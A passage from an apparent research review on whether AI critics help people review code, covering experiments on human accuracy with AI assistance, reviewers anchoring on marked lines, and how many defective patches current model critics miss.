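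McAleese and colleagues used difficult programming problems with test suites, so they knew which solutions were right. A contractor saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running any code. Critiques of both solutions raised accuracy slightly, but not significantly. The critic was an early version without the search step. The researchers suspect that it had too little computation, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find solutions to problems this hard but sampled the critic only once for each critique.

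In tests where people list flaws, every true comment from a critic counts, even a minor one, but in tests where they choose between two programs, a comment helps only if it separates the working program from the broken one. A critic that comments on both programs may not help the reader choose. Human-written critiques improved results in the 2022 trial, which suggests that the method can work if the comments are good enough. Models have improved greatly since these tests, so the weak results are little evidence about current critics. They do show that people can report more flaws without making better decisions.

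### Later experiments on accuracy

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 more often measured whether people with AI help gave correct answers. None of those described here repeats the CriticGPT experiment using a current model and code with known defects.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) comes fairly close to testing this, since people in its experiments judged critiques written by a model. On the mathematics questions, taken from the Chinese university entrance examination, people answering by themselves were less accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model's answers were right 46.1 per cent of the time. People's judgements were right 53.1 per cent of the time when they critiqued those answers, and 56.3 per cent when they assessed the model's critiques. People can thus improve on work they could not have matched, as the argument for critics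 predicts. But most of the improvement came from reviewing the model's answers, and reviewing its critiques added only about 3 points.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a creditor's paperwork justifies a ruling against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. Across 204 paired reviews, people with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24 to 34 per cent faster. The assistant cited passages in the documents, so users could check its claims at the source. However, these reviewers checked documents against a fixed list of requirements, which code reviewers seldom have.

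In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce an influential 2022 result. Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could discuss the questions with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model that had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. People improved after talking to the model but scored only 71 per cent, significantly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying its original answers.

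When the researchers looked again at the 2022 data, they found that participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Some of the earlier success could therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve. It also doesn't require finding mistakes in the model's reasoning, which is what a critic is supposed to help people do.

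Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both possible answers. They were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, it would support using critics, because a critique gives people the case against an answer they might otherwise accept.

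#### When the assistant is wrong

Average accuracy can hide a decline in how well reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. One form of help offered raters up to three candidate answers with short reasons. Another split the question into parts and filled in those that the assisting model was confident about. The most common answer among three raters was correct 62.5 per cent of the time without help, 61.7 per cent with candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with the question in parts.

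These averages combine two kinds of question. Let p be the share of questions that the model alone answers correctly, q₁ people's accuracy on those questions, and q₀ their accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. Then:

overall accuracy = p · q₁ + (1 − p) · q₀

For the candidate answers, the model was Anthropic's Sonnet, with p = 0.653. The reported results give:

without help: 0.653 × 76.2 + 0.347 × 36.7 = 62.5
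with candidate answers: 0.653 × 83.5 + 0.347 × 20.6 = 61.7

The total barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Splitting the question into parts, with Google's Gemini as the model, had a similar effect. When Gemini was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The share of detailed unsafe plans that people judged correctly fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with candidate answers, and to 84.9 per cent with the question split into parts.

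Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the drop. The assistants also lacked the web search that the benchmark models had on two sets of factual questions. However, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a related pattern on questions where the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, where they were wrong.

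These results do not apply directly to critics, because an assistant that proposes an answer encourages people to agree with it, whereas a critic's comment encourages them to object to the generator's work. Someone who trusts a critic too much will tend to reject sound code because of a false alarm, at least on the lines where the critic comments. In both cases, the danger is that people adopt the AI's mistakes.

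#### Evidence without a verdict

What an AI assistant shows people may matter as much as its accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using sentences from Gemini's answers that people had to check for factual errors. The assistant, a separate model, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether each claim was supported and gave a verdict. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence, and compared nine ways of presenting its work against giving people no assistance.

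People's accuracy improved significantly only when they saw search results and quotations without the assistant's reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were correct 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without help. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the assistant was right, but significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong.

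A critique of code usually contains a verdict, such as "This path test is insecure", and evidence that readers can check themselves, such as the request for "/safedir_private/x". Jain and colleagues' result suggests that the evidence is the safer of the two, though nobody in their study reviewed code.

The advantage also depended on who was reviewing. In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full version of the assistant, with reasoning, verdict and a confidence score, made them less accurate than they were without help. If the same holds for code, a critic that helps contractors who are new to a program could do little for the developers who maintain it, or even mislead them.

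## Do reviewers stop looking where the critic is silent?

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge one short answer, summary or sentence, which left little unmarked text to neglect. In a program of several hundred lines, a reviewer is more likely to concentrate on the lines the critic marked and skim the rest. Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it.

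### Twenty-nine developers and three kinds of review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, looked for this effect among 29 professional developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The study used six small but complete programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, each in a Java and a Python version of between 75 and 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 issues across the twelve versions, leaving out very obvious ones such as bugs that crash the program. Developers could run each program and a few basic tests.

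The plan was for every developer to review three programs, one under each of these conditions:

1. The developer worked without help.
2. The developer started from a review by GPT-4. To get it, the researchers simply asked ChatGPT for a detailed review of the program.
3. The developer started from a complete review, which named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote it by hand, had ChatGPT rephrase it and presented it as automatic.

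Developers who started from a review could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. Some developers didn't finish all three tasks, so the researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, chosen so that every condition covered the same programs equally often.

| Measure | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
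| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported about 50 per cent more issues than those without help, a statistically significant difference. But they found no more of the planted issues, even though GPT-4 had listed 42 per cent of those on average. They kept 89 per cent of the issues GPT-4 gave them and apparently found few planted issues beyond those it had listed.

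The additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for the other issues that people found without help, and 1.6 for the other issues GPT-4 raised. GPT-4 asked for explanatory notes on a method that was already clear, but missed a planted bug that made the number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

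Reviews also took about a quarter of an hour longer on average with either kind of help, although differences of this size could be due to chance. With the complete review, developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote all the comments themselves. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to the work of understanding each comment and checking it against the code. Developers who had found half of the planted issues were about as confident as those who had nearly all of them, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to what she has missed.

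### Less searching, or less left to find?

Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had marked and neglected the rest. Their main evidence is the number of distinct lines the developers commented on. In the Java version of the number converter, three developers working without help reported eight issues in places that only one of them commented on. Three developers with GPT-4's review reported only three such issues.

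The totals of 484 and 371 lines pool all the reviewers in a condition. Individual reviewers commented on about as many lines with GPT-4's help as without it, but those who had help commented on the same lines as each other more often. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because everyone who reviewed a given program with help started from the same list of comments. But the pooled total was 23 per cent lower with help, and it should have stayed level or risen if developers had searched just as hard and added GPT-4's comments to their own. This is reasonable evidence of anchoring, though one comment can cover a whole function, so a few broad comments could change the total a lot.

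The effect looks milder when measured by the number of issues reported. The programs contained four planted issues on average, and developers without help found about half of them, so roughly 5.7 of the 7.7 issues they reported had not been planted. Developers with the complete review kept its four issues and added 5.6 others, so the list evidently didn't stop them from looking for more problems.

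It is also unclear how many planted issues developers with GPT-4's review should have found. Suppose that GPT-4's list had nothing to do with which issues people find easy. A developer who kept its 42 per cent and then found half of the remainder, the rate people managed without help, would reach:

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

The actual median of 50 per cent is far lower. But developers could search as carefully as ever and still finish at 50 per cent if GPT-4 listed only issues they would have found anyway. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since an issue that is easy to find tends to be easy for both GPT-4 and people. Comparing how often the two groups found the issues missing from GPT-4's list would help distinguish between these explanations.

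With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment also can't rule out a fairly large benefit or harm. The researchers' statistical model estimates how GPT-4's review changed the odds of finding a planted issue (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it). The best estimate is no change, but the reported standard error gives a 95 per cent interval from about half the odds to twice the odds. If half of the developers would find an issue without help, anywhere from a third to two-thirds might find it with GPT-4's review. The real uncertainty is wider because the model treats several issues found by one person as independent.

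Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their study may be too small and ask others to repeat it. Two years later, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still cited it as the controlled evidence that AI reviews redirect reviewers' attention.

### Why OpenAI's raters gained more

The raters in OpenAI's two experiments found more flaws when they had a critic. The quality of the critic most likely explains the different result. CriticGPT was trained for the job and caught many more known bugs than a contractor working alone. GPT-4, with a one-sentence request and no special training, listed 42 per cent of the planted issues, slightly fewer than the developers found by themselves.

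In both experiments, people with a critic's help found about as many defects as the critic did alone. Contractors with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT, and developers with GPT-4's review found only slightly more planted issues than GPT-4 had listed. The complete review fits this pattern too. On this reading, the experiments don't conflict, because a critic helps when it finds more than the person would alone and adds little when it finds about the same. But in both experiments, reviewers caught few of the defects that the critic missed.

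The complete review contained no false comments, so developers who kept every comment were right to do so. It therefore did not test whether they would have rejected a false one.

The length of the code could also matter. The answers in the CriticGPT experiment were short enough to read in full, including the parts the critic hadn't marked. In a 500-line program, most lines have no comment, so anchoring is more plausible in the developers' task, but the experiment had too few reviews to compare short programs with long ones.

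The kind of issue differed too. According to the percentages Tufano and colleagues give for each language, 34 of the 48 planted issues were maintainability problems and only 14 were functional defects. In one Python program, they split a simple condition into two branches that did the same thing. They report that GPT-4's review didn't help developers find more "high-severity" issues, but by this they mean the planted ones, most of which were not bugs. Their model accounts for some types of issue being harder to find than others, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4's review helped more with bugs than with duplicated code, so a benefit for bugs alone could have gone unnoticed.

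### When a comment works as a reminder

Comments can also make people search more widely. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) studied, before AI reviewers were common, what happens when a reviewer sees a colleague's comment before starting. The 85 participants, most of them programmers, each reviewed one code change containing three bugs, two of the same kind and one of another. Half saw a comment pointing out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers then counted who found the other two bugs.

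In one code change, the comment was about a missing check for null, Java's marker for an absent value. Reviewers rarely look for this when the value is passed into a function, because they assume the calling code has checked it. In the other, the comment was about an unusual input that the code handled wrongly, a kind of bug reviewers normally look for.

| Comment about | Found the second bug of that kind, with and without the comment | Found the bug of the other kind, with and without the comment |
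|---|---|---|
| a missing null check | 13 of 21, and 2 of 17 | 14 of 21, and 14 of 17 |
| an unusual input | 10 of 22, and 8 of 25 | 13 of 22, and 16 of 25 |

Only the effect on the second null bug was statistically significant, and it was very large. The comment reminded people of a kind of bug they would otherwise have ignored. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments are useful reminders, and they found no reason in their data to hide them from later reviewers.

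The evidence that a comment reminds reviewers to look for one kind of bug is much stronger than the evidence that it doesn't distract them from another. In both code changes, people who saw a comment were somewhat less likely to find the other kind of bug. Across the two changes, 63 per cent of them found it, compared with 71 per cent of those who saw no comment. That gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real effect of the same size. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger experiment would find at most a trivial effect, which seems too confident given the difference of 16 percentage points in the first code change.

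A single comment from a colleague also differs from a critic's report. One comment obviously leaves work to do, and these participants were told to find as many bugs as they could. GPT-4's reviews in the 2024 experiment listed nearly nine issues each, and a reviewer could mistake one for a complete review. Both effects may well occur together. A critic's comment on the "/safedir" test might lead a reviewer to check every other place where the program compares paths but pay less attention to the part that calculates prices.

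### What reviewers prefer, and what persuades them

If a ready-made list narrows attention, a critic could withhold the list until the reviewer asks for it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten employees each reviewed two of the company's own pull requests with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini, which could search the code and the written requirements. For one pull request, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it answered only when the reviewer asked a question. The researchers designed the second version partly because of the finding that reviewers drift towards marked lines.

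Most participants preferred to have the review at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask the assistant when they knew the code well or wanted to keep control. One participant worried about getting "a bit colored" by the assistant's suggestions and missing something else. Another thought the ready-made review would most help colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it. That is a fair point, because those colleagues weren't going to look closely anyway.

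Aðalsteinsson and colleagues didn't count the defects that people found, so their study can't show which arrangement works better. Participants' preferences are a doubtful substitute for that count. One participant said they would let the AI "do most of the work" on small, low-risk changes, and a reviewer could like the ready-made list because it saves them from searching for defects themselves, which is also what makes it risky. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on the choice between these arrangements, including tests of whether reviewers check an AI's claims before acting on them.

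A more recent experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), measured how often people follow an AI reviewer's recommendation. In it, 34 people, about half of them software developers, accepted or rejected small changes to a public collection of Python algorithms. Each change came with a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants followed it 67 per cent of the time when it came alone, 89 per cent when review comments gave the reasons, and 77 per cent when the system also highlighted the relevant code and explained each comment there. Only the difference between 67 and 89 per cent was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

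Comments clearly persuade people, but in this experiment the recommendation always matched what the project had actually decided, so nobody had the chance to follow bad advice. All the remarks expressing doubt about the AI's reasoning came from people who saw the fullest explanations. One of them noticed that the reasons didn't support the recommendation and overruled it. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail gives developers something specific to dispute, but they offer this only as a hypothesis for later testing, because the drop from 89 to 77 per cent was not significant after correction. An error in their shuffling procedure also made some changes appear more often with one kind of explanation than with another, so the changes themselves may account for part of the differences in agreement.

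### Looking first, then reading the critique

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers write their own comments before they see an automatic review. The reviewer then searches the whole program without hints, and the critic can only add to what she has found. This approach wouldn't save time, and the researchers didn't test it. Some remedy would be useful, since 46 per cent of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

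The direct evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's advice comes from tasks that don't involve code. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which people followed wrong AI recommendations less often when they had to make a provisional decision first. However, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) did not find this benefit. Its participants over-relied on the AI about equally often whether they saw an explanation comparing two options after their first decision or an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice.

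These experiments concern people who accept a wrong answer. A code reviewer with a critic can also be misled by comments that are all correct but miss some defects. A first pass without the critic addresses this problem more directly, because the reviewer has already looked at the lines the critic leaves unmarked. This reasoning, which is not an experimental finding, suggests that the case for reviewing first without the critic may be stronger in code review than the mixed results elsewhere imply.

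Deciding first has its own risk, since people may defend what they have already said. In the experiment with teaching videos described earlier, experts who had committed to a rating seldom revised it, even when the AI's assessment was correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate before they see a model's, but leaves open whether this prevents harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first view. In code review, it would make sense to ask for comments in the first pass and leave the verdict until after the critique, so that reviewers can add the critic's findings without having to reverse an approval.

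People might also rush a compulsory first pass, particularly if they know that a critic's list is coming. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives some reason for concern about added work. In its randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task, and requiring them to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Correcting errors differs from reading code unaided, but both give careful reviewers more work than careless ones.

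Letting reviewers choose when to consult the critic may avoid some of this. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's recommendation and a second opinion. When both always appeared together, people followed bad recommendations less often but also rejected more good ones. When people could choose whether to ask a peer for a second opinion, they sometimes followed fewer bad recommendations without rejecting more good ones. One of the WirelessCar participants proposed something similar for code, where the assistant summarises the change, the reviewer looks for problems, and only then does the reviewer ask the assistant, "Are there any further issues?"

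It would not be hard to build a review tool that keeps a critic's comments collapsed until the reviewer has submitted her own. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar interface in randomised trials at Meta. Reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Collapsing the fixes, so that they stayed hidden unless the reviewer opened them, removed the delay. The trials did not test critiques or measure missed defects.

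The critique could also go to the author before any reviewer sees the code. Respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues rated a check by the author or an AI tool before human review as the most helpful of the proposed workflow changes, though the survey did not measure whether it caught more defects. If the author fixes what the critic found and the tool hides the resolved comments, the reviewer sees no marked lines that could draw her attention. She may still read less carefully because she knows an AI has already checked the code.

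## How many defects do current critics miss on their own?

In the experiments with CriticGPT and with GPT-4's reviews, people who worked from a critic's comments found few further defects themselves, so the defects a critic misses matter even when a person makes the final decision. In tests of models from 2026, critics accepted anywhere from about 1 per cent to more than half of defective programs. Much of that variation comes from the choice of defects, particularly whether the code had already passed its tests.

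### Bugs that ordinary tests would catch

The lowest miss rates come from short programs with known bugs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judge Python and Java programs against written requirements. The models accepted 1.0 per cent of the buggy programs when they gave only a verdict, and 0.8 per cent when they also had to explain the problem and fix it. One buggy function, meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, got stuck repeating the pair (14, 21) when given (35, 21). Claude Haiku traced the calls, identified the faulty line and fixed it.

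Mahmud (2026) found much the same in *RTLReviewBench* for digital circuits written in Verilog. Eleven of twelve models accepted at most 3.5 per cent of the buggy circuits. They were far less dependable on correct circuits, rejecting between 2 and 59 per cent.

Neither result says much about latent defects. Most of Farrag's buggy Python programs fail the ordinary tests supplied with them, so a team that ran those tests would need no critic to find out. (In one of the benchmarks, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them, which Farrag had to correct first.)

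Artificial bugs are also easier to spot than models' own mistakes. Mahmud compared two faulty versions of each of 42 circuit designs, one with a single automatic edit, such as a swapped operator, and one that a model had got wrong on its own. The twelve reviewing models missed 9 of 504 artificial bugs and 28 of 504 natural ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right. Critics like CriticGPT learned mostly from bugs that people had inserted, so their scores on such bugs probably overstate how well they catch natural ones.

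### Patches that had already passed

A real patch from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, shows what a harder defect looks like. Django, a framework for building websites in Python, lets programmers search for records in which a field is empty by setting an option called `isnull` to true or false. The task was to make Django refuse any other value. An AI agent added this condition, along with a test, and raised an error whenever it held:

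`self.rhs not in (True, False)`

The check is in the right place and appears to match the requirement. But Python treats the integer 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 counts as a member of the list and still passes the check. The agent's patch failed the project's official test.

Guo and colleagues studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, of which 101 were defective, and 76 of those left out some required behaviour. Omissions are hard to see in a patch because it shows only what changed. Shown only the patch, Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, accepted all nine omissions in one set, and GPT-4.1, also old by now, caught 27 per cent of that set's defects.

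Passing tests is also easier than satisfying a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches by older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that had passed an automated grader. They would have rejected between half and two-thirds of these patches, depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written patches in the same blind review, so some of the rejections reflect strict reviewers rather than worse code.

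*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of whether current models catch plausible-but-wrong patches. It used 90 Django patches written by AI agents, all of which had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Of these, 55 were labeled wrong and 35 correct, based on a stronger set of tests, SWE-ABS, and a later check of every label. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models saw the original issue and the whole repository, and could write and run their own tests. They were instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

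| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
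| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

Even the best setting let through 45 per cent of the wrong patches. Two of the three researchers belong to Trust My Bot, a project whose software has an AI reviewer check every code change, so if anything the result goes against their interest.

More effort helped every model. Almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort, while Sonnet and Haiku improved a good deal between medium and high. Opus did worse at low effort partly because it wrote 18 of its 90 reviews without reasoning first. It approved the patch each time, including six wrong ones. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus at medium effort, and cost about a twelfth as much, though the sample is too small to show that they are equally good.

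The patches all came from one well-known project, and Opus had apparently seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the text of an issue, it could reproduce most of the changed lines. At high effort, it accepted 57 per cent of wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix, compared with 31 per cent when it could recall only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may compare a patch with the fix it remembers and accept the patch if the two are similar, although the issues it remembers could instead be harder to review. On private code, where it has no fix to remember, the rates could differ.

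### What 1,000 patches would look like

These rates are easier to judge on a stream of incoming work. SWE-ABS rejects 16.7 per cent of the Django patches that pass the original tests, so suppose that 1,000 such patches arrive, of which 167 are wrong and 833 correct. Across all nine settings in the table, the Claude models rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews and correct ones in 27 of 315. At those rates:

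wrong patches rejected: 167 × 205/495 ≈ 69
correct patches rejected: 833 × 27/315 ≈ 71
wrong share of the patches accepted: 98 / (98 + 762) ≈ 11 per cent

The critic is nearly five times as likely to reject a wrong patch as a correct one. But half of the patches it rejects are correct, because correct patches outnumber wrong ones five to one. The critic reduces the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7 to about 11 per cent. With Opus at high effort, that share would fall to about 9 per cent.

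### Reading the same program eight times

If one review misses a defect, a second might find it. Dong (2026) tested this in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* with CrossAudit, a system that has one company's model check the work of another's. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, typically about six lines long. Dong kept those that passed the tests the model could see, then ran a larger, hidden set of tests on them. This gave 110 defective programs and 910 correct ones, of which Dong sampled 150. The critic, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each program eight times without running it. A program counted as flagged if any reading reported a problem serious enough to block it.

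One reading flagged 10.7 per cent of the defective programs on average, and eight flagged 30.0 per cent. If the readings had been independent, each with the same 10.7 per cent chance of flagging any defective program, eight of them should have done far better:

1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ ≈ 0.60

They reached half of that because the critic kept finding the same defects, flagging some programs repeatedly and others hardly ever. The eighth reading still added about 2 points, so further readings would have caught a few more defects.

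Each additional reading also gives the critic another chance to flag correct code. After eight readings the critic had flagged 16.0 per cent of the correct programs, up from roughly 4.5 per cent after one, judging from Dong's figures. Recall rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each extra point of false alarms, and this ratio barely changed with more readings. Pooling twenty readings by three models raised recall to 48.2 per cent and flags on correct programs to 36.0 per cent.

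Repeating a review cannot help if the critic gives the same answer every time. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, none of the verdicts changed. Mahmud took a majority vote over five answers from each of three models. All five answers agreed on at least 93 per cent of the circuits, and voting never raised accuracy.

Dong also tested the critic on programs with deliberately inserted bugs, and it flagged 90 of 92 (98 per cent), compared with 30 per cent for natural bugs. The two sets came from different programming problems, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that recall measured on inserted bugs may overstate recall on natural ones.

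### One sentence that doubled recall

Recall alone doesn't show how well a critic distinguishes defective programs from correct ones, because a critic that rejected every program would have perfect recall. Dong's critic, GPT-5.6 Terra, had a recall of 30 per cent and flagged 16 per cent of the correct programs. It did better than rejecting 30 per cent of programs at random, which would give the same recall but flag 30 per cent of the correct programs.

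It is also easy to move. Dong added one sentence to the critic's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. Recall over eight readings doubled, from 30.0 to 60.9 per cent, and flags on correct programs rose from 16.0 to 36.7 per cent. Here is what the change would mean for 1,000 programs with Dong's mix of defective and correct code:

| | Original instructions | With the added sentence |
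|---|---|---|
| Defective programs flagged, of 108 | 32 | 66 |
| Correct programs flagged, of 892 | 143 | 327 |
| Share of flags that fall on defective programs | 18% | 17% |

The sentence mostly made the critic object more often. The critic became no better at telling defective programs from sound ones, and in a smaller trial Dong could not show that code revised after the more critical reviews passed more hidden tests. A team might still prefer the results in the second column if a missed defect does far more harm than a wasted check.

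The task description had an effect of similar size. Each scientific program was written as one step of a larger research problem, and the critic was first given the whole problem as the task. It flagged 87.7 per cent of the defective programs and 68.7 per cent of the correct ones, sometimes because a single step didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task to describe the step, the figures fell to 72.8 and 36.0 per cent.

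The rule for counting a flag can reverse a ranking. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as the model that wrote the code, blocked only 4 of the 110 defective programs over eight readings, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 33. Sonnet also blocked fewer correct programs, 5 of 150. When Dong counted every problem the critics mentioned, and not only those they graded as serious, Sonnet flagged 59.1 per cent of the defective programs and 34.0 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 34.5 and 19.3 per cent for Terra. Sonnet reported more problems but graded fewer of them as serious, so its low block count is weaker evidence than it looks against letting a company's models check each other.

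The comparison was also flawed because Sonnet ran at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so its eight readings added little beyond the first. The same flaw affects the test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own code and caught 12.7 points fewer than Terra. On the scientific programs, where Haiku ran at its usual settings, it was 46.9 points behind Terra but again flagged far fewer correct programs. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a shared maker, and experiments that pair different models are a better guide.

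A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did somewhat better on both counts. With four readings, it flagged 32.7 per cent of the defective programs and 10.7 per cent of the correct ones. It still missed about two-thirds of the defective programs, and its lead over Terra's eight readings is small enough to be uncertain.

Measured false-alarm rates can be too high, because code that passes its tests may still be wrong. The six models Farrag tested rejected 16.0 per cent of the supposedly correct programs when they had to explain and fix what they rejected. Farrag then searched for inputs on which those programs failed, and found real defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier check against the best public tests. Reclassifying these programs and correcting some other labels lowered the rate to 5.9 per cent. Many of the defects were in Java translations, such as a calculation that overflows when a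 number gets too large. In one group of 39 newly confirmed defects in published reference solutions, a model that rejected the program had named the actual problem in 29, but the benchmark had counted those objections as mistakes.

### Checks that need no judgement

Some defects don't need a critic. Dong built 74 small packages of scientific results, each with a program, a log of its run, a file of results and a short report. A faulty copy of each package contained one wrong number. In 49 copies, the number disagreed with another file. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results and the report, so the files were consistent with each other.

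| Check | Inconsistent numbers found, of 49 | Consistent false numbers found, of 25 | Sound packages flagged, of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that trace each number to its source | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Model critic, four readings | not measured separately | 23 | 12 |

The model could see the output of the fixed rules, so its own ability to find inconsistent numbers is unknown. It found most of the consistent errors by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated that a quantity reported as 1000 should be 1. Of its 12 flags on supposedly sound packages, 8 identified real mistakes in how Dong's study had assembled them.

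Running each program again and comparing the output with the report caught 70 of the 74 faults. A critic was useful here because it could partly substitute for a run that nobody had done. On tables of scientific data, the rules and the critic complemented each other better. The rules found 92 of 140 faulty tables, the critic found 65, and together they found 112. For example, the critic flagged an average atomic radius that was impossible given the range of the atoms, but it never flagged duplicated rows.

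For code, the equivalent of such a rule is a test that covers the disputed behaviour. Guo and colleagues gave the results of the official tests to six AI reviewers, none of them a current frontier model. Five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches, and two of them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, judged all 122 patches correctly. But a team that had those tests could run them without a reviewer.

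The result is useful as an upper limit, and Guo and colleagues did far worse without the official tests. They had a model write new tests, kept only those that failed before the patch, and added errors from static analysis. This method caught 76 per cent of the defects but also rejected 66 per cent of the acceptable patches, mostly when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the reviewer had to decide. Tests of behaviour that is already known add little. When Farrag showed critics the results of running the examples printed in the requirement, false rejections fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

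### Requirements nobody wrote down

Some of these misses may not be the critic's fault. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the description doesn't mention empty lists. If the program raises an error on an empty list but a hidden test requires it to return nothing, the benchmark counts the program as defective. A critic that had only the task description would have no grounds for rejecting it.

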